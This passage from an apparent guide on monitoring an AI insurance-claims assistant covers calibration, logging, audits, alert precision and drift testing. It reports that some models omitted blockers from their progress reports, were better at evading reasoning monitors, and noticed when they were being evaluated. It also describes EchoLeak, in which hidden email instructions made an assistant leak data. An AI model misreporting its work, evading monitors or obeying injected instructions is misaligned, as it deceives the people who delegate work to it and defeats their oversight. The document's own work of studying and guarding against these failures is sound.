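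To address the second objection, the insurer should pay more attention to what the near misses involved. It should group them by cause and potential severity, and thoroughly investigate even a single event if little stood between it and serious harm. It should also look for dangerous failures that have never produced a near miss, because a log with few entries doesn't rule them out. Whether the law requires anyone to report a near miss is a separate question.

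### Wrong outputs that look certain or complete

A false-confidence event is a wrong output that a system presents as certain or complete, whether or not anyone relies on it. This is a working term that no standard defines. The closest established word may be "confabulation", which NIST uses in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) for false content that a system states confidently. Most people call this hallucination. Neither word fits an agent that leaves a failed step out of its report, or a numerical score that is too high.

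The false-confidence label applies whether or not the error causes harm. An invented exclusion is also a near miss if a handler catches it, or an incident if the claimant loses money because of it. The insurer should record false confidence separately from the outcome, because it affects the chance that the next error goes undetected.

The claims assistant can show false confidence in a score, in a text or in an account of its own work. For example, it may give a wrong draft a score of 0.99, cite a clause that does not exist, or write that it verified a repair estimate when the contractors' register was offline. These failures need different checks. Comparing scores with audit results will reveal the bad scores, but comparing the cited clause with the policy will reveal an invented clause faster. Both checks may miss a false claim of verification, because the payment can be correct even though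 nobody verified the estimate.

### Calibration and the high-confidence error rate

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For every score *s*:

P(the draft is right, given a score of *s*) = *s*

Of 1,000 drafts with a score of 0.90, about 900 should therefore be right. Auditors rarely have enough drafts with exactly the same score to test this, so they group similar scores together. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between accuracy and confidence across the groups, weighted by size:

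ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − average scoreₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of drafts in group *k*, and n is the total.

Suppose that 400 of the 500 drafts in the bad week's audit have scores of 0.99 or higher, averaging 0.995, and that 388 of them are right. Accuracy is 97%, so the gap is 2.5 percentage points. The other 100 drafts have an average score of 0.90, and 95 are right, so the gap is 5 points. The calibration error is the average gap weighted by group size, 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 5, or 3 points. It doesn't show that the assistant is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Overconfidence is more dangerous here because a handler is more likely to skim a draft with a score of 0.99.

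The insurer therefore also needs the error rate among drafts at or above some high score *t*:

high-confidence error rate = wrong drafts scoring at least *t* ÷ all drafts scoring at least *t*

Of the 400 drafts that scored above 0.99, 12 (3%) were wrong. Those 12 made up 71% of the 17 wrong drafts, but that share would be high even for a well-calibrated assistant if nearly all its drafts scored above 0.99.

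Good calibration alone does not make a score useful. If the assistant gave every draft a score of 0.98, its scores would match the 2% baseline error rate but would not help handlers decide which files to open. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, adds that calibration helps only if something downstream acts on the uncertainty. In the claims office, a low score has to send the file to a person with time to read it.

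### Are 12 wrong drafts out of 400 too many?

If the scores were calibrated, each of the 400 drafts would have at most a 1% chance of being wrong, so the auditors should have found no more than about 4 errors. They found 12. Even if every draft had exactly a 1% chance of error and the errors were independent, only about 1 in 1,200 samples of this size would contain 12 or more, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

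The true rate is less certain. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* is:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400) ≈ 0.0085, or 0.85 percentage points

Wilson's method is better for calculating the range because errors are rare and the method remains reliable for proportions near zero. It gives a 95% interval from 1.7% to 5.2%. If 8,000 of the week's 10,000 drafts have scores this high, that interval corresponds to between about 140 and 410 wrong drafts, compared with at most 80 if the scores were accurate.

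This calculation accounts only for random sampling error. The insurer examined this week because it was bad, so the result looks worse than a typical week's would. It should repeat the test on later audits before concluding that the scores are always this unreliable. The errors may also be related. If one misread storm clause caused nine of them, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine, and the real interval is wider.

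The auditors can be wrong too. If they mistakenly reject 1% of correct drafts, about 4 of the 12 errors are theirs. That leaves 8 real errors, and an assistant with a true error rate of 1% would produce 8 or more about one time in 20. A second auditor should therefore check all 12 files and a sample of the drafts that passed.

Very high scores are difficult to confirm. If auditors find no errors in *n* drafts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*. They would need 300 error-free drafts to support a claim of 99% accuracy, and 3,000 to support 99.9%.

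Once the insurer has enough audits, it can correct the scores by showing handlers the observed accuracy instead, so a draft in the top group appears as 97%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a simple adjustment of this general kind, fitted on cases with known answers, greatly improved the calibration of image and text classifiers. But the adjustment is only as good as the cases it is fitted on, and a new policy wording or model version can make it obsolete.

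### How well language models judge their own answers

A language model can express confidence through the probabilities it assigns to words, the number it gives when asked how sure it is, or how often it repeats an answer. These measures can differ. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the original model's word probabilities were well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After the further training that turned the model into an assistant, the error rose to 0.074.

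In early tests, the confidence that models stated in writing was too high. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that models were overconfident and mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, published by OpenAI researchers later that year, tested models on short questions with a single correct answer. Models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated it. The researchers also asked each question 100 times, and for the strongest model, the frequency of its most common answer was a better guide to accuracy than its stated confidence.

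Repeating a question does not help with the consistent failures that Kelly and colleagues found, because when a model makes the same mistake each time, its answers appear highly reliable. Asking the claims assistant the same question five times would expose intermittent errors but could make a consistent misreading look more credible.

One cause of overconfidence is the way developers score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests award nothing for "I don't know", so a guess always has the better expected score. The paper proposes penalties for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*), answering has a better expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above *t*. For an assistant that should pass a claim to a human unless it is 99% sure, a wrong draft would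 have to lose 99 times as many points as a right one earns.

Newer models have improved on some related measures. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities than GPT-5.6 Sol. But an insurer cannot infer from this what a score of 0.99 means on a flood claim. The calibration studies also used older models and questions much shorter than a claim file. The provider should explain how it produces the score, and the insurer should test the score on its own claims.

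### Invented sources and the Deloitte report

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund on a contract worth about A$440,000 for a report on the country's system for enforcing welfare rules. The report contained fabricated citations and other errors from OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to the OECD's *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors*, an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the fabricated citations. The report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of the model.

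The invented references had authors, titles and dates like the real ones, and nothing in the original text marked them as doubtful. They passed Deloitte's review and the government's before an outside reader caught them. If each of 140 references has a 99% chance of being real, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are real is about one in four.

The OECD classifies the Deloitte case as an incident, partly because false information in an official report can harm government decision-making. The clearer harm is financial, since the government paid for substandard work. Deloitte maintained that its main findings were unchanged. That may be true, but readers had less reason to trust them once some of the cited evidence turned out not to exist.

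Checking that a source exists takes much less work than checking a whole argument. The insurer can have ordinary software compare every clause the assistant cites with the text of the customer's policy, and block the letter if there is no match. Someone who understands the policy still has to judge whether the clause applies to the claim, because the assistant may quote a real clause that does not.

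### Work that an agent reports as done

An agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a file system, and then reports back. The person who delegated the task often sees only the report, so the result can look finished even if a file was missing and the agent worked around it without saying so.

In November 2026 OpenAI found that two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did in two tests (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, calls this "blocker deception". Both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace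 tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published eleven weeks before this document, reported a large fall in deception. OpenAI stressed that people who delegate work need truthful progress reports, but cautioned that its measure captured only one aspect of honesty. The November result supports that caution, because it shows that a new version can behave better in most respects and still give a less complete account of its work. A deployer should test for unmentioned obstacles each time the provider changes the model.

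OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. This is good evidence that deployers can influence the behaviour. A company that runs the model in its own software would have to write similar instructions and test whether they work there.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is more pessimistic about the results. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that things are getting worse. Some evidence supports him. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when someone was evaluating it, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither result shows that the model hides obstacles more often in real use, but both are reasons to check its reports against records it did not write.

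For the claims assistant, that could be a log kept by the surrounding software. If the draft describes a repair estimate as verified, the log should contain a successful query to the contractors' register for that claim. If the query failed or was never made, this is a false-confidence event, even if the auditors agree with the payment. The insurer can run this comparison on all 10,000 drafts because no person has to decide what the claimant should have received. It will miss cases where the query succeeded but the assistant misread the answer.

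### When people accept wrong advice

Whether a false-confidence event becomes an incident often depends on the person who reads the output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

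Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 management consultants. The researchers designed one task, which involved combining spreadsheet data with interview notes, so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, and those who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. The same study found large benefits on tasks that suited the model, which staff would lose if they were told to distrust every output.

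The wording of an answer also affects trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own uncertainty, people judged the answers more accurately. This remedy requires well-calibrated confidence scores, because wording based on a bad score would mislead people more.

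The insurer cannot measure over-reliance by how often handlers approve drafts. If 98% of drafts are right, a careful handler and one who approves everything will have similar approval rates. The useful measure is the catch rate:

catch rate = wrong drafts that handlers correct ÷ all wrong drafts

In the bad week, handlers corrected 6 of the 17 wrong drafts in the audit, a catch rate of 35%. Suppose they caught 3 of the 12 with scores of 0.99 or higher, and 3 of the other 5. A gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in five, so it is weak evidence that high scores made handlers careless. A quarter's worth of audits would be more informative. Even if the gap persisted, the reason may be that errors with high scores are harder for anyone to spot.

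The insurer could separate these explanations by hiding the score on a random half of claims and comparing the catch rates. It could also ask some handlers to make their own decision before they see the draft. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs of this kind reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations of the advice did, although people liked the most effective designs least. The main drawback is that handlers who decide every claim themselves would lose much of the speed the insurer bought the assistant for, so the insurer might reserve the extra step for refusals and large payments.

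## Collecting signals from a system in use

The insurer can learn of an error from its own auditors, the assistant's logs, software that screens drafts, the handlers who correct drafts, or people outside the office. Each source has gaps. For example, the weekly audit is too small to catch rare faults reliably, and handlers can't correct an omission they don't notice. Logs are the most basic source because staff need them to check signals from the others.

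### What a log must hold

The insurer refused the claimant's flood claim under an exclusion her policy did not contain. An investigator can't tell from the draft alone whether the assistant received the wrong policy, misread the right one, or got an error from the policy database and invented a clause. The investigator also needs a record of what the assistant received and did at each step.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information that investigators need. The table adapts this list to the flood claim and adds the permissions and approvals that security guidance calls for.

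| Record | Contents | Question about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Claim number, times, coded IDs for the handler and session | Which events belong to this claim, and in what order? |
| Versions | Model, standing instructions, surrounding software, settings | Did anything change shortly before the error? |
| Inputs | Everything the model received, with the source of each document | Did it have the right policy? |
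| Outputs | The draft, its confidence score, any reasoning the model wrote | Where did the exclusion first appear? |
| Tool actions | Each query or other action, its result, any error | Did the policy database respond? |
| Permissions | What the assistant could read or do, and who approved it | Could it open other customers' policies? |
| Human actions | The handler's edits and approval | Who approved the refusal, and when? |

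Providers may change a model without changing its name, which makes the version hard to record. The test system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore logs both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports. It also logs the complete text sent to the model at each step, so nobody has to guess the input from the output.

Records of individual steps are essential. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes logs of a whole run from logs of single calls to a model or tool. A run-level log might record only that the assistant finished the claim, while a call-level log would include the failed database query. The model's written reasoning is useful too, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

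These records may sit in several places, such as the claims system, the provider's servers and the policy database. Attendees at NIST's workshops said that logging across distributed systems is difficult. The insurer can make it easier by attaching the same claim number to every record. The software around the assistant should write the log, and the assistant should have no permission to edit it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

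The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains. But *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the legal provisions don't specify fields for tool calls, and that the six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices an attack that builds up gradually. Providers may keep data for much less time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers could arrange for no storage. The flood claimant waited eleven weeks for her money, by which time a 30-day copy would have been deleted. The insurer should therefore keep its own log at least until the appeal deadline, and longer if an investigation is open.

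### Privacy and the analysis of large groups

Claim files contain medical reports, bank details and home addresses. Keeping them longer helps investigators but exposes more people if the log leaks. Replacing names with codes only partly protects people, because attackers can sometimes identify them from the remaining details, as Sidhu and colleagues note. For example, a neighbour could recognise a claimant from the only house fire in a village that month. The insurer could keep version numbers and error codes for years, delete full files sooner, and require a manager's approval to open a full file.

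Another approach is to let software read the records and show staff only summaries of large groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude chatbot. A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and is instructed to leave out private details. The software converts these summaries into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts, and uses them to group the conversations. It discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.

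Clio matched the correct categories with 94% accuracy in a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

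For safety investigations like that one, however, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Clio therefore protects privacy least in the use that most resembles incident monitoring. With the protections on, Clio can miss small groups. If the insurer ran a similar system each week with a minimum of 50 claims per group, a fault that caused 40 wrong flood refusals a week would not appear in the results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

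Researchers disagree about how well these protections work. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and received only grouped results. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from those results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found in tests on a local copy of Clio that such layered protections can leak private details, and they argue that the audit did not rule this out. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be a serious risk. The audit is good evidence only about the data it examined.

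*Urania* (2025) presents an alternative that does have a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and any set of possible results, S. The method must satisfy:

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

If ε and δ are small, the published results would be almost as likely without any given record, so they reveal little about it. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applied Urania to requests for images from Nano Banana, Google's image generator, so the method already works on real conversations. Differential privacy usually requires adding random noise, which can hide small groups. The insurer would still have to open individual files to find out who lost money.

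### How much a random audit can find

A random audit can find errors that nobody has noticed or complained about, but it needs a large sample to find rare ones. If a fault affects a share *p* of claims and auditors review *n* claims at random, the chance that they see at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 in every 1,000 claims and auditors always recognise it, they need to check about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance of seeing a case, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The weekly audit of 500 claims has only about a 39% chance. Reaching 95% would take six weeks, during which the fault would affect about 60 claims. If auditors recognise the fault only 80% of the time, they need to check about 3,740 claims for the same 95% chance.

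Finding one case may not be enough, because auditors already expect about 10 wrong drafts a week and may treat the new one as ordinary. Recording the cause of each error would help them notice when the same fault returns.

The insurer can improve its chances by sampling more heavily where it suspects a problem. Suppose the fault occurs only in flood claims, and 1,000 flood claims arrive each week. The same 10 bad drafts are then 1% of the flood claims, so auditing 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad draft. Adding these extra claims to the random sample would distort the overall error rate, so the insurer should report them separately or weight them by their share of all claims before it tests whether performance has fallen.

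### Corrections, complaints and outside reports

Handlers produce a signal whenever they change a draft, with little extra work. Studies of AI-drafted medical notes suggest that this signal is valuable but noisy. Human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to the review *For the record*. But many edits don't correct errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* found that clinicians corrected details such as names and doses, and also turned paragraphs into lists and moved text between sections. The insurer should therefore ask handlers to mark whether each edit changed a fact, the decision or only the wording.

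Omissions are particularly hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is absent. Reviewers also differ in what they correct. An audit of 50 drafts in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one invention, a note of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the invention, but the least experienced left it in. One case is too little evidence to generalize about experience, but it shows that whether an error is corrected can depend on who receives the draft.

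Asking staff to rate drafts may yield few ratings. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI system for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. If staff choose which drafts to rate, those ratings may also be unrepresentative.

Complaints can reveal harm that appears only after a letter has gone out. But an attendee at NIST's workshops warned that people often ignore automated requests for feedback, or answer only when they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may not report a problem if the reporting process is burdensome or they don't know about it. Claimants who file in a second language might suffer more errors and still complain less. The insurer could put short instructions for complaining in every letter, in the claimant's language, and use the audit to check whether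 groups that complain less also have fewer errors.

Outside researchers look for weaknesses that ordinary claims may never expose. Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that allowed hidden instructions in an email to extract confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Hidden instructions in an invoice might affect the claims assistant in a similar way. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that eight clearly described bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. The main limitation is that outsiders rarely have access to a company's logs, so they may be able to prove that an attack works without knowing whether anyone has used it.

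### Classifiers and models that grade drafts

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as harmful and harmless drafts. Unlike the auditors, it can screen all 10,000 drafts a week. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers screen in several layers: fast classifiers check inputs and outputs during use, slower ones examine whatever the first layer flags, and providers periodically review the logs for problems that both missed.

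Classifiers can make systematic mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The results generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. But the classifiers wrongly flagged monster statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with résumés. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the ratings.

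The insurer could also ask a general language model to grade each draft against written questions. This is more flexible than a classifier, but the results depend heavily on the wording. Anthropic warns that if a question asks a model to identify a problem in every conversation, the model will find one, however small. In the pilot, Anthropic removed one question's results because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. A question such as "What is wrong with this draft?" should therefore allow the answer "nothing". Auditors should also grade some of the same drafts themselves, since the model may share the assistant's misunderstanding of a policy.

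### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose that 20 of the week's 10,000 drafts would cause serious harm, and a classifier catches 90% of them, or 18. It also wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,980, which is about 299. The insurer therefore receives about 317 alerts, of which only 18 are real. The share of alerts that are real is called precision:

precision = 18 / 317 ≈ 5.7%

Harmless drafts outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so even with a 3% false-positive rate, about 94% of the alerts are false. If each takes ten minutes to check, the week's alerts take 53 hours. A reviewer who has dismissed 17 in a row will expect the next to be false too and may begin to skim, a problem known as alert fatigue.

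The insurer can change the classifier's settings or add a second check. In the table, the stricter setting catches 70% of harmful drafts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The second check keeps 95% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones.

| Arrangement | Alerts a week | Real alerts | Harmful drafts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 317 | 18 | 2 |
| Stricter setting | 64 | 14 | 6 |
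| Original setting plus second check | 47 | 17 | 3 |

The stricter setting misses more harmful drafts, but with fewer alerts to review, people might still find more of them. If tired reviewers recognise 60% of the real alerts among 317, they find about 11 harmful drafts. If they recognise 90% of the real alerts among 64, they find about 13. The second check looks better still, but it works this well only if it doesn't repeat the first classifier's mistakes.

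Reviewers also need a system for deciding which alerts to check first and who should check them. A refusal that could leave a family without a home should come before a small underpayment. If 40 alerts concern the same flood exclusion, the software should combine them into one and display the number of claims. Sidhu and colleagues recommend prioritising and merging alerts in this way, but say the rules for suppressing alerts must be open to audit and must never hide serious categories or new types of anomaly. The insurer should also have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts.

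The classifier's misses are much harder to measure than its false alarms. Only 2 harmful drafts remain among the 9,683 it did not flag, so an audit of 500 unflagged drafts has about a 10% chance of including either one. It is more practical to test the classifier on harmful drafts the insurer already knows about from earlier incidents and near misses, but that test can overstate the classifier's ability to catch new kinds of error.

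### What Microsoft's incident records show

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The researchers compared these services with Microsoft's other cloud services, using records from the company's incident management system for June 2020 to February 2024. For the general comparison, they collected hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI that staff had mitigated or resolved, and an equal number from other cloud services. Microsoft uses "incident" mainly for service failures and poor outputs, whether or not they harmed anyone.

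| Measure | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among those that monitors detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among those that people detected | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigate | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

Incidents in generative AI services took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate. Only this ratio is meaningful. Microsoft's policy prevented the researchers from publishing actual numbers, so the units of time could be hours or days.

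The 11.0% is a share of alerts, so it should be compared with the claims classifier's 94%, not its 3%. The difference may be large partly because the systems look for different things. One of Microsoft's monitors raises an incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. A fault that affects many calls at once is easier to distinguish from normal operation than one bad refusal among 500 drafts.

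To study causes and fixes, the researchers read a smaller set of high-severity incidents, excluding false alarms. Two of them labelled each incident independently and agreed closely, although the agreement they reported came from the best of several rounds of labelling. Of the incidents, 49.8% involved slow or failing services, 35.7% failed deployments, and 14.5% invalid outputs, which included malfunctioning content filters.

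Infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of these incidents, configuration problems 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' use of the service 14.1% and operating errors 12.7%. The cause was often hard to tell from the symptom. For example, a faulty processor could make a model produce gibberish, so an insurer that sees strange drafts should ask the provider about its hardware as well as the model.

Engineers usually restored service without changing the code. They used improvised fixes in 22.4% of cases, compared with 54.7% in other cloud services, and returned to an earlier version or configuration in 15.2%. Another 19.7% of incidents resolved on their own. Code changes fixed only 7.6% of incidents, although code bugs caused about three times as many. Engineers also worked faster when they had a troubleshooting guide. Chen and colleagues credit the guides, but problems that have a guide may simply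 be more familiar and easier to solve.

The study is strong evidence that monitoring at a large, experienced company still depended heavily on people. It doesn't prove that AI services are inherently harder to monitor, because 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Microsoft had also adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. The monitors were less varied too, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 for other services. Results may differ at other companies, and Microsoft's own monitoring may have improved since February 2024.

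The 38.3% also leaves out problems that nobody detected, so the insurer can't use it to estimate what share of wrong drafts its own software will miss. A second study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), is little help here because it sorted 156 high-severity incidents into infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine and operational failures, none of which is specifically for plausible but wrong answers from a service that is otherwise working normally.

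## Testing whether performance has fallen

The auditors expected about 10 wrong drafts in their weekly sample of 500 claims and found 17. Before the insurer reacts, it has to ask separately whether the claims have changed, whether the assistant makes more mistakes than it did at launch, and whether an alternative, such as last month's version of the model, would work better. The claim files alone can show that the claims have changed. To measure mistakes, the insurer also needs correct answers, and to judge an alternative, it has to compare it with the current assistant on the same claims.

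### Harmless drift and hidden decline

Changes in a system's inputs often do no harm. After a hailstorm, the share of roof claims may double, but the error rate will stay at 2% if the assistant handles roof claims as well as any others. Performance can even improve. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a model that predicts incomes from 1994 census records. When the researchers switched from men's records to women's, the model's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points. An alarm based only on inputs would have gone off even though performance had improved.

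Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. A drift test that used the images and the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, but the model's average score for recognising 14 conditions barely changed. That average may have hidden real changes. When the researchers altered the mix of hospital sites in another experiment, the averages changed by less than 3%, but the scores for single conditions were more sensitive.

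Performance can also fall while the inputs look the same, for example after the insurer rewrites its storm rules or the provider updates the model. A test of the inputs cannot detect either change.

Engineers watch a model's inputs for drift because the correct answers needed to measure its performance often arrive late. A lender, for example, may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted. But Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, warn that the size of a drift in the inputs reveals little about its effect on performance. Losing a whole group of data fields may do little damage, while slightly outdated values in one field may do a lot.

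They also show why it is risky to estimate performance without new answers. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. If recorded listening drops, customers may be losing interest and so be more likely to cancel, or a broken link between databases may be recording zeros for people who listen as much as ever and are no more likely to cancel than before.

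Leest and colleagues compared two ways of estimating current performance from old customer records with known outcomes. The first, reweighting, gives old customers more weight if they resemble current ones, which assumes that the customers have changed. The second, matching, pairs each current record with an old one and uses the old record's outcome, which assumes that only the way the data is recorded has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of classification performance that runs from 0 to 1.

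| What really changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was right. When both things changed, assuming that nothing had changed was more accurate. The insurer would face the same ambiguity if claims without photographs suddenly became common, because claimants might have stopped sending pictures or the upload page might have broken.

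### Comparing launch data with current data

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same source. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose such tests for medical prediction models. They consider current monitoring too manual and sporadic, and cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

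Their proposal has separate tests for the data and for performance. Each begins with a null hypothesis, H₀, which the test rejects only if the observed data would be too unlikely under it:

Data: H₀ is p₀ = p₁

Performance: H₀ is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

Here p is the distribution of the data and M is a measure of performance, such as accuracy. For both, 0 means at launch and 1 means now. The tolerance τ is the largest drop in performance the organisation will accept, and it depends on how much harm the errors do.

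For a single number, such as the amount claimed, one option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares the share of each sample that falls below a given value, and finds the value where the gap, D, is largest. At the 5% level it rejects H₀ if

D > 1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁) / (n₀ × n₁))

With 10,000 claims from launch and 10,000 from this week, the limit is about 0.019. If 40% of claims were under $2,000 at launch and 42% are now, the test will report a change, even though such a small shift is unlikely to matter. With small samples, a test can miss large changes. With 500 X-rays in each set, Kore and colleagues' drift test missed every increase they tried in the share of male patients, and with 4,000 it needed an increase of 40% to detect a change.

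To test performance, the insurer needs audited drafts from both periods. Suppose its 2% baseline comes from an audit of 2,000 drafts at launch, of which 40 were wrong. Adding this week's 17 errors in 500 gives 57 wrong drafts in 2,500. If the error rate has not changed, only chance determines how those 57 are divided between the two periods. A computer can simulate this by randomly splitting the 2,500 drafts into groups of 2,000 and 500, counting the errors in the smaller group, and repeating the process thousands of times. Dolin and colleagues recommend this permutation procedure because it can turn almost any measure of difference into a valid test. Here, about 4.8% of the splits would put 17 or more errors in the smaller group, so the result is only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

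If the insurer knew that the baseline was exactly 2%, the evidence would look stronger. For independent errors, the binomial formula gives

P(17 or more errors in 500) = Σ C(500, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.026, summed from k = 17 to 500

An unchanged assistant would have a week this bad 2.6% of the time, which is not the same as a 2.6% probability that the assistant is unchanged. The week's error rate is 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 2.1% to 5.4%, so the true number of wrong drafts among the 10,000 could be from about 210 to 540. Related errors or stricter auditing would make this range too narrow.

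The choice of test matters a great deal when errors are rare. *When to Trust a PFN* treats a drop in accuracy as harmful only if it exceeds √(ln(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of cases and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. The rule comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded measure and does not depend on how rare errors are. With 500 claims and δ at 5%, the cut-off is 7.7 percentage points, so the insurer would ignore any error rate below 9.7%.

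Dolin and colleagues also suggest testing case features and correctness together, which could reveal that errors have moved from motor claims to flood claims while the total stayed the same. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, and it doesn't cover generative models, so the insurer can use the tests but cannot assume that anyone has tried them on a system like its own.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

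A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the insurer runs one every week for half a year, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.74

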